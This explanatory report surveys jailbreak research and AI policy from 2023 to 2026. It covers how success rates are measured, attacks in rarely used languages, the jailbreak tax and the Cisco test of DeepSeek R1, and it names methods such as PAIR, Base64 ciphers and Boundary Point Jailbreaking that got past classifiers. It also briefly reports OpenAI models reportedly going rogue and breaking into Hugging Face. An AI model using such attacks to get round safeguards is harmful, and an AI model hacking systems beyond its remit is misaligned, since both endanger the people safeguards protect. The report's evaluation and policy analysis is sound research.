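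Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published a policy brief by the researchers in January (Stanford HAI, 2024). They wrote that companies that let customers train closed models brought the risks of those models closer to those of open ones, so a government that regulated only downloadable models would miss part of the problem.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has defences that the maker of an open model lacks. It can inspect the examples that customers upload, mix safety examples into the training and close the accounts of abusive customers. These measures don't guarantee that the model's safeguards will survive fine-tuning, but they give the company a chance to notice if customers try to remove them.

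### Whether open models were to blame

Critics of open models had two good arguments by the end of 2023. Attackers can study an open model's parameters closely and develop attacks on it without its maker knowing, then use those attacks on closed products. They can also permanently remove an open model's safeguards and share the altered version. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, explained why open releases are irreversible. A hosting site can delete a model, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral had published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

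Later measurements support the concern about safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the British government's red-team lead Xander Davies reported that open-weight models were, overall, 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some closed systems, however, were no better protected than open ones.

The best reply is that closed models failed too. OpenAI and Google kept their parameters secret, but the July attacks still got GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to comply with between about half and nine-tenths of the forbidden requests. OpenAI's own customisation service then allowed the October result. In the later study that Scientific American described, the jailbreaks worked less often on the open Vicuna (35.9%) than on GPT-4 or Claude 2. Keeping a model closed lets its maker add defences, but the maker still has to build them.

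Open models are also useful to defenders. University researchers can rarely look inside a commercial model, so an open one may be their only way to study how an attack works. Fredrikson said in the university's announcement that understanding how to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence, and that many proposed defences for image-recognition systems build directly on the attacks. NTIA also said that open models let academics and non-profits take part in safety research.

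The more persuasive of the two arguments against open models is that their safeguards can be permanently removed, because this is a real difference between open and closed models. How much the difference matters depends on how dangerous a model is without its safeguards. The models of 2023 were probably not very dangerous, but a much more capable model could be dangerous enough to make this argument decisive.

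The July attacks are a weaker reason to restrict releases. Thousands of people already had copies of the small models the team used to develop the attacks, and no new law could have taken those copies back. Claude 2's result also suggests that a closed model's maker could do a good deal to resist such attacks, but it is hard to say how much of that result was due to Anthropic's work, because the team used a model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

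### The US executive order and the Bletchley summit

The US government was already working on AI policy when the paper appeared on 27 July 2023. Six days earlier, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the administration had said it was developing an executive order. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate hearing on 25 July, two days before the Times story, that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if powerful enough ones became available.

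President Biden signed the order on 30 October. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning very large models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. This wording suggests that the order's drafters did not trust safeguards to hold, which is consistent with that year's jailbreak research. It could equally reflect ordinary legal caution, since companies might otherwise have used a weak filter to escape the rules.

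Section 4.6 of the order dealt with open models. It named the removal of safeguards as one of the risks of releasing a model's parameters and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and recommend a policy. The order did not restrict such releases. It cited neither the July paper nor any other research or news story. Executive orders normally don't cite such sources, so the omission is little evidence of what the drafters had read. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

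Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government had announced the summit in June, before the paper came out, so the press coverage in July can't have prompted it. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious harm through misuse or loss of control. The declaration mentions neither jailbreaks nor open models and cites no research. It is not binding, but governments have continued to hold summits in the same series. The most lasting of the summit's other results was the AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched there to test models itself.

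### The British finding on basic jailbreaks

The new institute, or AISI, published its first detailed test results in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. It examined five models from major companies and reported on the safeguards of four. It found all four "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". When the institute used its own fairly simple attacks and made five attempts at each question, every model complied at least once with almost every harmful question. One model complied with up to 28% of the institute's private set of harmful questions without any attack.

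AISI also checked whether an attack made a model's answers worse. It could not safely publish correct answers to harmful questions, so it compared the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects before and after the attack. Accuracy did not fall substantially, which was indirect evidence against the view that jailbroken answers are mostly nonsense.

The institute's 14 references include neither news stories nor the July 2023 Carnegie Mellon paper. They do include HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that the institute used in its tests. Zou and Wang, who co-wrote the Carnegie Mellon paper, also helped write HarmBench, so they influenced the British government's tests through later academic work rather than through press coverage. This is the clearest link between the Carnegie Mellon team and any of the official documents.

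The press reported the institute's finding accurately but in livelier language. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* stayed close to the institute's own words. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* was sarcastic about the "shocking" news that AI systems might be less safe than their makers suggested. Readers could not learn from either article which products to avoid, because AISI had replaced the models' names with colours. This anonymity spared the companies the kind of embarrassment Microsoft had suffered over Sydney. AISI sent each developer detailed findings about its own model, so any repairs that followed probably resulted more from those private reports than from the articles.

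The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and has kept it testing safeguards. The institute later followed up its May 2024 result, finding that some models had become much harder to jailbreak but that none was immune.

### The American decision to monitor open models

In July 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, published the policy study that Biden's order had requested. The agency had received 332 public comments and held two public events, and it said the study rested largely on what it heard. It concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open models were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) summarised this as monitoring the risks while leaving currently available models unrestricted.

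The report accepted much of what the critics said, including that people could strip the safeguards from an open model and distribute the result. It also warned that experiments on open models could reveal ways to exploit closed ones, because the two share properties. This is the July paper's central finding in general terms, but the passage does not name the paper, its authors or any news story. The report added that users could defeat the safeguards of closed models with jailbreaks they found online or through customisation services like the one in the October research.

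NTIA reached a permissive conclusion despite these risks because it counted only "marginal" risk, meaning the danger that open models add to what closed models and other technology already make possible. Under this test, evidence that closed models also fail weakens the case for restricting open ones. The 2023 research therefore supported both sides, since it showed that open models help attackers and that attackers could get similar results from closed models.

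In mid-2024, NTIA judged that no available model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet, but it expected that later models might change that judgement. It also conceded that, under its approach, proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come only after its release, when nobody could take it back.

A rule based on the order's definition would probably not have prevented the July attacks anyway. NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and some of the models the Carnegie Mellon team used had only 7 billion. The others had 13 billion, but the definition also required that a model pose a serious risk to national security, and they were far too weak to do so.

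The report remained only as advice after the order that had commissioned it was revoked. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the report and encouraged companies to release open models, partly so that American models would become the world's standard. By then, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had made open models a matter of national rivalry as well as safety.

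The dispute continued into 2026. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying American regulators to restrict open models because of the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Both companies sell closed models, so they would benefit commercially from such restrictions, whether or not their argument is sound.

Supporters of open models gained an example that year when OpenAI's models broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. The company could not use leading American models to defend itself because their guardrails did not distinguish attackers from defenders, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues*. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, its co-founder Thomas Wolf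 said the attack had strengthened his belief that open models should be widely available for defence. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this view because it hosts open models, but the incident does show that strict safeguards can obstruct the people they are supposed to protect.

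## What the success rates in headlines measure, 2024 to 2026

In July 2023 the Carnegie Mellon team reported success rates of 86.6% against GPT-3.5 and 2.1% against Claude 2. Such rates depend on the product, but also on what researchers ask, how often they try and what they count as a success. Between 2024 and 2026 researchers showed how much these choices matter. In one comparison, the same kind of attack scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

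### How researchers produce a success rate

Researchers start with a list of forbidden requests. Many use AdvBench, which has 520 and was released by the Carnegie Mellon team with its paper. The researchers apply the attack to each request, send the result to the model one or more times, and have a judge decide which answers succeeded. The judge can be a person, another AI model or a simple program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". A request usually counts as a success if any attempt worked, so the rate is a share of requests, not of answers.

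The lists vary in quality. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the AdvBench requests all ask for instructions for a bomb. Other lists included questions that GPT-4 would answer without a jailbreak, which inflates the success rate, and one asked for classified information that no model is likely to have.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

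1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, and 400 give about 98%. The higher figures come only from repeating the same attack.

Real requests vary in difficulty, which changes the result. Suppose instead that a model always refuses half of the requests and answers the other half 2% of the time on each attempt. The success rate on a single attempt would still be 1%, but after 90 attempts it would be about 42%, because repetition never works on the first half. Converting a published rate for many attempts into a rate for one, or the reverse, therefore requires the results for each request.

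Published comparisons sometimes ignore the number of attempts. In *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, the testing firm Promptfoo criticised a comparison between the best of 392 attempts and a single attempt. It recommended stating the number of attempts beside every rate, along with how many attempts a typical success took and what that success cost.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of useless answers and grades 50 answers to each request, it will record a success on about 39.5% of requests even if every answer was useless.

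### Attacks in rarely used languages

In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 would respond to forbidden requests if a user translated them into languages scarce in its training data. They put the 520 AdvBench requests to the model in 12 languages and translated the answers back into English. The attack worked on 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English.

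The 79% combined four languages, and a request counted as a success if the attack worked in any of them. The individual rates were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. Four independent attempts with those chances would have succeeded on about 84% of requests, so much of the high total comes from having four tries. The researchers described the attack as equal to or better than leading jailbreaks. One of those, AIM, succeeded on 56% of requests with a single attempt each, which was higher than the rate for any one language.

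Yong and colleagues judged the answers themselves and counted one as a success if GPT-4 engaged with the request and stayed on topic, even if the answer was incorrect or incomplete. About two-thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were too unclear to count either way. In some, GPT-4 misunderstood the request, for example by taking a computer "script" to be the script of a play. The researchers acknowledged these problems and noted that AIM produced more detailed answers. But the paper's abstract described the successful answers as providing "actionable items", which is more than the counting rule required.

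The press repeated the stronger version. New Scientist's story of 24 October 2023 appears on the aggregator Best of AI under the headline "GPT-4 gave advice on planning terrorist attacks when asked in Zulu". The Decoder reported that the model gave actionable recommendations 79% of the time, without mentioning the unclear answers. Search Engine Journal called the rate "stunning". ITPro said in the headline of *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* that the chatbot had detailed how to make explosives, but the article gave the lower rates for single languages and mentioned incomprehensible responses.

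Some reporters were more careful. The Register warned in January 2024 that GPT-4 might produce nonsense, in a passage that a translators' forum quoted under the title *Leveraging MT to sabotage AI systems*. The Register also tried the attack and got an answer, which the technology site BGR thought sounded like nonsense. When BGR's reporter repeated the request, ChatGPT refused, and BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info* concluded that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the flaw. One refusal is weak evidence of a fix. Yong and colleagues had also told OpenAI about the flaw before they published, so even if OpenAI did fix it, it may not have been responding to the press.

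Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, were excited by the Scots Gaelic result and tried to reproduce it, as they recount in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*. The Brown paper had printed the alarming first lines of an answer about explosives. GPT-4 gave the Berkeley team a similar opening, but the rest of the answer was vague advice that would have been of little or no use to a bomb-maker. The team found the same weakness in other published jailbreaks.

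The 43% for Scots Gaelic may still have been accurate by the Brown team's own rule, because GPT-4 had not refused. But the impression that the answers were dangerous, which had made the story newsworthy, did not replicate.

### A judge that looks for useful answers

The Berkeley team responded by building a benchmark called StrongREJECT. It has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and non-violent crime, and each has an answer that a person can check. An AI judge reads every response and scores it with a formula:

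score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not, and a refusal always gets a final score of zero. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the benchmark converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is neither specific nor convincing also scores zero.

To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. A program that only looked for refusal phrases overrated the answers by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. The phrase-matching program also ranked the attacks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks it ranked highest tended to be among those people ranked lowest.

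The team then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1. Many that had reportedly worked almost every time scored below 0.2. Two methods, PAIR and PAP, did much better, and no other method averaged more than 0.37 against GPT-4o.

An attacker who used the best of the jailbreaks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model, so these low scores did not mean the models were safe. Repeated attempts raise that figure, as they did the 79%, but a determined attacker can make repeated attempts too. A single score therefore can't describe both how well a typical jailbreak works and how often a patient attacker succeeds.

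StrongREJECT's formula rewards specific and convincing answers without directly checking that they are true, so fluent but wrong instructions could still score well.

### The October 2026 comparison of judges

Nguyen and colleagues, at universities in Germany and Sweden, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 requests from AdvBench, which gave 150 cases per attack. They compared three judges. The first counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger Qwen3 model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions and counted answers scoring above 0.5 as successes.

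| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The language attack ranked first with two judges and last with the one that checked whether answers were useful. The researchers examined 50 answers from Vicuna and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English. Those answers contained no refusal, so the phrase-matching judge counted them as successes.

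The judge using the StrongREJECT instructions looked stricter than the trained classifier, but it was not always stricter. The classifier scored every DeepInception attempt as a failure, while the StrongREJECT judge scored more than a third as successes. This disagreement alone does not show which judge was wrong, and the two may have been measuring different things.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many attempts they allowed. On Vicuna, a method called rewriting initially had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When they allowed DeepInception five answers instead of one and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. A reporter comparing the two attacks would have named a different winner depending on which result they used.

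In a separate experiment without a jailbreak, the researchers asked Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests once, and none of the judges recorded a success. They then asked each request 100 times at an ordinary setting. Every request produced at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and the judge using StrongREJECT's instructions found a useful answer to half of them. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. Some of the remaining answers were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

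The study has considerable limits. Its models were small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna dated from 2023. The researchers ran the full experiment once and did not claim the differences were statistically significant. They did not check their Qwen3 judge against human ratings, and its verdicts may have favoured PAP and PAIR, because the same model helped carry out both attacks. Their records also leave some doubt about which answers each judge saw.

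None of this is likely to explain a gap of 93 percentage points, particularly since the researchers found so many bare translations when they read the answers. But the 2.7% is not a corrected figure for GPT-4 in 2023. A small model may handle Zulu or Scots Gaelic much worse than GPT-4 did, and its answers would then be less useful to an attacker.

### The case for dismissing jailbreaks

A sceptic can argue from these findings that most jailbreak stories report very little. The answers are often wrong or empty, as the Scots Gaelic case showed. A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested their 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o using ordinary exam questions, which it would answer without a jailbreak. The model normally got 75% right, but nearly every jailbreak lowered its accuracy, and those based on Base64 encoding cut it to below 15%. The jailbreaks that were best at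 preventing refusals also tended to reduce accuracy the most.

Even a good answer from a jailbroken model may be available elsewhere. The Berkeley team chose requests that a person with internet access could find good answers to within an hour, so that publishing the responses would do no harm. A perfect StrongREJECT score is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreak made an attacker more capable. NTIA had reached a similar view of weapons information in mid-2024.

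Jailbreak success rates do not measure how much a model adds to what people can do without it, because jailbreak tests have no comparison group working without the model. HotHardware's *OpenAI Assesses Threat Level Of Its ChatGPT AI Creating A Bioweapon* described a study that included such a group. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and set them all the same tasks, giving some only the internet and others both the internet and GPT-4.

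The argument is sound against many individual headlines, but it does not cover every kind of harm. The text of a threatening letter or a piece of racist propaganda is itself harmful, even if the attacker could have written it without help. The argument about wrong answers is also weaker when an attacker can ask 100 times and recognise a good reply, although a novice may be unable to recognise one. Two studies have since tested in detail the claim that jailbreaks weaken models.

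### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave a name to the accuracy that a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they worked with harmless questions that have known answers. They made models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, broke that refusal with eight different attacks, and compared the answers with those of the original model. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

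jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

The study measured accuracy only on questions where the jailbreak worked, which kept the quality of the answers separate from the success rate. PAIR cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics by about 91%, which would take it from 94% to roughly 8%. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly, as did further training that reversed the refusals. There was no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

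PAIR was one of the two methods the Berkeley team had considered effective. The test results may differ because one test required specific and convincing text while the other required a correct number. PAIR rewords requests, and rewording can easily spoil a mathematics problem while leaving a request for general advice intact.

The researchers also tested attacks against a commercial model's real safeguards. They reworded mathematics problems to appear to be about crime or weapons, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Accuracy did not fall less in larger versions of Llama 3.1 than in smaller ones, so in 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have expected this loss to persist as models improved.

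*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 study by four Anthropic researchers (Zhu, Wang and colleagues), found the opposite trend. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real products, not from academic papers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of drawing out a correct answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would try to.

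When jailbroken, the least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Even then, it did better on every set of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lost less accuracy partly because many of the jailbreaks disguised the request in a cipher, and they could read ciphers that weaker models could not.

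The most worrying result concerned Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed in February 2026. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protected with its strongest classifiers, it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers. These success rates are imprecise because there were so few requests. They also measure only how often the classifiers failed to block a request, not whether the answers would have helped anyone. The accuracy tests provide some evidence about how useful the answers would have been.

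Zhu and colleagues cautioned that they studied only one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They also noted that most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an attacker could not have used the ability those jailbreaks preserved, and that the loss in performance was larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate how much jailbreaks impair the extended help a weapons project would need.

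The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2026 study left out school mathematics and the attacks PAIR and TAP, which had caused the largest losses of accuracy in 2025, so it did not show that those attacks no longer reduce accuracy. Both teams found that some attacks caused almost no loss, as the AI Security Institute had in 2024. The loss depends on the attack, the model and the task. A company can argue that a particular jailbreak ruined a particular answer if it has tested this, but it can't assume that jailbroken models are generally too impaired to be dangerous. Anthropic's researchers reached the same conclusion about their own company's products.

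Neither study tested the sceptic's best remaining argument, that the information is available elsewhere. That argument weakens as models become more capable. Jailbreaking a model that provides no more than a search engine adds little, but it could add a great deal if the model can do things that few experts can and the jailbreak preserves those abilities.

Testing a model without safeguards is one way to find out what it could contribute. OpenAI gave outside experts a version of GPT-4 without safeguards before its launch, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). One of them, a specialist in accidental conflict between countries, spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly in that version, to see the upper limits of its knowledge. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers more access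 to such versions so that they could measure the jailbreak tax on dangerous tasks directly.

### What a single percentage can support

A reporter who has only a success rate can write that the safeguards failed in a test and, if the rate is high and the judge was reasonable, that the failure was not a fluke. The rate may depend on many attempts or on skills that few users have, so it is not the chance that an ordinary user will get a forbidden answer on the first try. It also does not measure danger, because it may count useless answers and does not account for what the attacker could have found elsewhere.

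An official can fairly compare two companies' models if the same team attacked both with the same requests, number of attempts and judge. Even then, the result may hold only for that attack. Claude 2, for example, had contrasting results against two different attacks. The 100% success rate that testers reported against the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 needs the same scrutiny as any other rate.

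The most useful addition to a published success rate would be the rate for the same requests, made the same number of times without the jailbreak. If simply repeating the requests works nearly as well, the jailbreak adds little. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend showing how the rate rises with the number of attempts, and reporting the severity of an answer separately from the chance of getting it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is one attempt to grade jailbreaks by more than their success rate.

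Low jailbreak success rates need as much scrutiny as high ones, and companies have a reason to publicise the low ones. Llama 2 refused every harmful request when each was put to it once in plain wording, but it complied with some when the requests were repeated.

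## DeepSeek, national rivalry and safety tests, 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek had reportedly trained it for about $6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were spending. Stock markets fell on the news on Monday 27 January. By the end of the following week, researchers had announced that R1 failed every jailbreak test, and authorities in Italy, Texas and Australia had restricted DeepSeek's products. The tests exposed a real weakness, but the authorities acted mainly out of concern for users' data.

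### The Cisco test

Kela, a firm that sells intelligence about cybercrime, gave an early warning about R1. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 January that Kela had jailbroken the model "across a wide range of scenarios" and considered it significantly more vulnerable than ChatGPT. One of Kela's methods was a role-play much like DAN, which was by then more than two years old.

Cisco published the best-known test on Friday 31 January. Its researchers came from Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought, and worked with academics at the University of Pennsylvania. They wrote that they decided to test R1 because the media had discussed its abilities at length but had paid little attention to its security. Press coverage of DeepSeek therefore helped prompt the test, which the press then covered.

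The team drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, the standard set that Britain's AI Security Institute had also used. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. The researchers set the models to give their most predictable answers, and people helped check which jailbreaks had worked. The assessment cost less than $50. R1 complied with all 50 requests, and the results for four American models varied widely.

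| Model | Maker | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That is true of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but R1 and Llama 3.1 differed by only two of the 50 requests. If R1's true attack success rate had been 96%, the same as Llama's, it would still have failed all 50 about 13% of the time (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13, assuming the requests are independent). The test therefore can't show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1. Cisco also counted affirmative answers without reporting whether they were accurate enough to be useful.

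The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but they had not tested this, and their own results fit it poorly. OpenAI also trained o1-preview to reason, yet that model resisted the attacks best. Llama 3.1 came from a company with a far larger budget and did almost as badly as R1. A reader commenting under the post offered the simpler explanation that DeepSeek had put little effort into safeguards.

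Cisco had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers said their method was similar to the one in Cisco's AI Defense product, and recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails. That interest may help explain why the post focused on the model already in the news and included so little about Llama 3.1. It doesn't make the figures wrong, especially since the requests came from a public benchmark and university researchers took part.

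### How the press used the comparison

Tangermann wrote in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, which Futurism published the same day, that WIRED was the first to spot Cisco's post. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* repeated two of WIRED's interviews. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, said the result pointed to a trade-off between cheap development and investment in safety. Alex Polyakov, who runs another security company, Adversa, said that every method it tried had "worked flawlessly" and that many had been public for years.

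Several outlets compared R1 with American models, but they chose different ones. A second article in Fortune (2025) compared R1's 100% failure rate with 26% for o1-preview. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the rates for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that did best. SecurityWeek singled out o1 and reported that the other models' rates ranged from 36% to 96%.

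Gizmodo reported Llama's 96% alongside o1's result. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* did too, and called the Llama figure "equally alarming". It also gave a rate of 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. The name seems to combine GPT-4o, which had that rate, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wccftech wrongly credited the 50 tests to Adversa.

There was a case for comparing R1 with o1, its closest American equivalent. But readers who saw only that comparison would have concluded that Chinese models were unsafe and American ones fairly safe. Llama's figure would have shown them that at least one leading American model was about as easy to break. Some commenters on Cisco's post noticed this, and one wrote that the only new thing about R1's problems was the model's nationality.

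Another test, published three days after Cisco's, gave little support to a division by nationality. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI found that R1's guardrails were "illusory and easily removed". They said the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, whose makers let customers train them further. They were examining the weakness that the Stanford and Princeton team had found in GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. By that measure, what mattered was whether outsiders could retrain a model, and an American model could fail as badly as a Chinese one.

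### Bans and restrictions on DeepSeek

On 30 January, the day before Cisco published, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered two DeepSeek companies to limit their processing of Italian users' data, with immediate effect. According to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the companies had claimed that they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. The Garante called their reply entirely unsatisfactory and opened an investigation.

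Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January, the same day as Cisco's post. *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025) also listed five other apps, including the social network RedNote and the share-trading services Webull and Moomoo. Share-trading apps can't be jailbroken to write malware, so the apps' Chinese connections explain the list much better than weak AI safeguards do. Governor Greg Abbott had banned TikTok from state devices in 2022 and had issued four directives against Chinese influence two months before the DeepSeek ban.

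The Australian government followed on 4 February, banning DeepSeek from government devices. Its Department of Home Affairs had concluded after a risk assessment that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025). The department's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) made the ban mandatory for government entities.

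U.S. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, announced a bill on 6 February to ban DeepSeek from federal employees' official devices. They introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), the next day. The announcement, Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), cited new research about links between DeepSeek's code and the Chinese Communist Party, not jailbreaks. In a press release quoted by FedScoop, Gottheimer cited "deeply disturbing evidence" that China was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, compared the bill to the existing federal ban on TikTok.

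In March the two representatives wrote to state governors, urging them to pass similar bans. The Office of Rep. LaHood said the aim was to keep a leading adversary from getting sensitive state, federal and personal information. An April report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described DeepSeek as a tool for spying, theft and evading American export controls. Texas extended its own list of prohibited technologies the following January (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026).

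| Date | Measure | Stated reason | Jailbreak test in the stated reason? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy limits DeepSeek's use of Italians' data | Privacy | No | Garante privacy |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas bans DeepSeek from state devices | Espionage and data harvesting | No | Office of the Texas Governor |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices | Security, including data collection and foreign access | No, a departmental risk assessment | Startup Daily |
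| 7 February 2025 | US representatives introduce a federal device ban | Data theft and national security | No, research on links to the Chinese Communist Party | Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer |
| March 2025 | The bill's sponsors urge governors to ban DeepSeek | An adversary's access to sensitive information | No | Office of Rep. LaHood |
| January 2026 | Texas adds more Chinese technology to its list | Data harvesting | No | Office of the Texas Governor |

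None of the stated reasons involves a jailbreak test or a news story about one. Cisco's test came too late to influence Italy's decision and almost certainly too late to influence Texas's. The press had reported Kela's findings before either decision, so the dates do not rule out their influence. The stated reasons are better evidence on that question.

The measures were also poorly suited to addressing jailbreaks. A device ban keeps official information off Chinese servers, but it does not stop a criminal from downloading R1 at home, and few governments worry that their own civil servants will ask a chatbot for malware. Security research may still have influenced some of these decisions. The firm Wiz had found that DeepSeek was exposing sensitive internal data, and FedScoop mentioned this in its report on the bill. But that finding was about data, the officials' stated concern, rather than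 jailbreaks.

### The American government's own test

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, so the decision to test them was political, regardless of the results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

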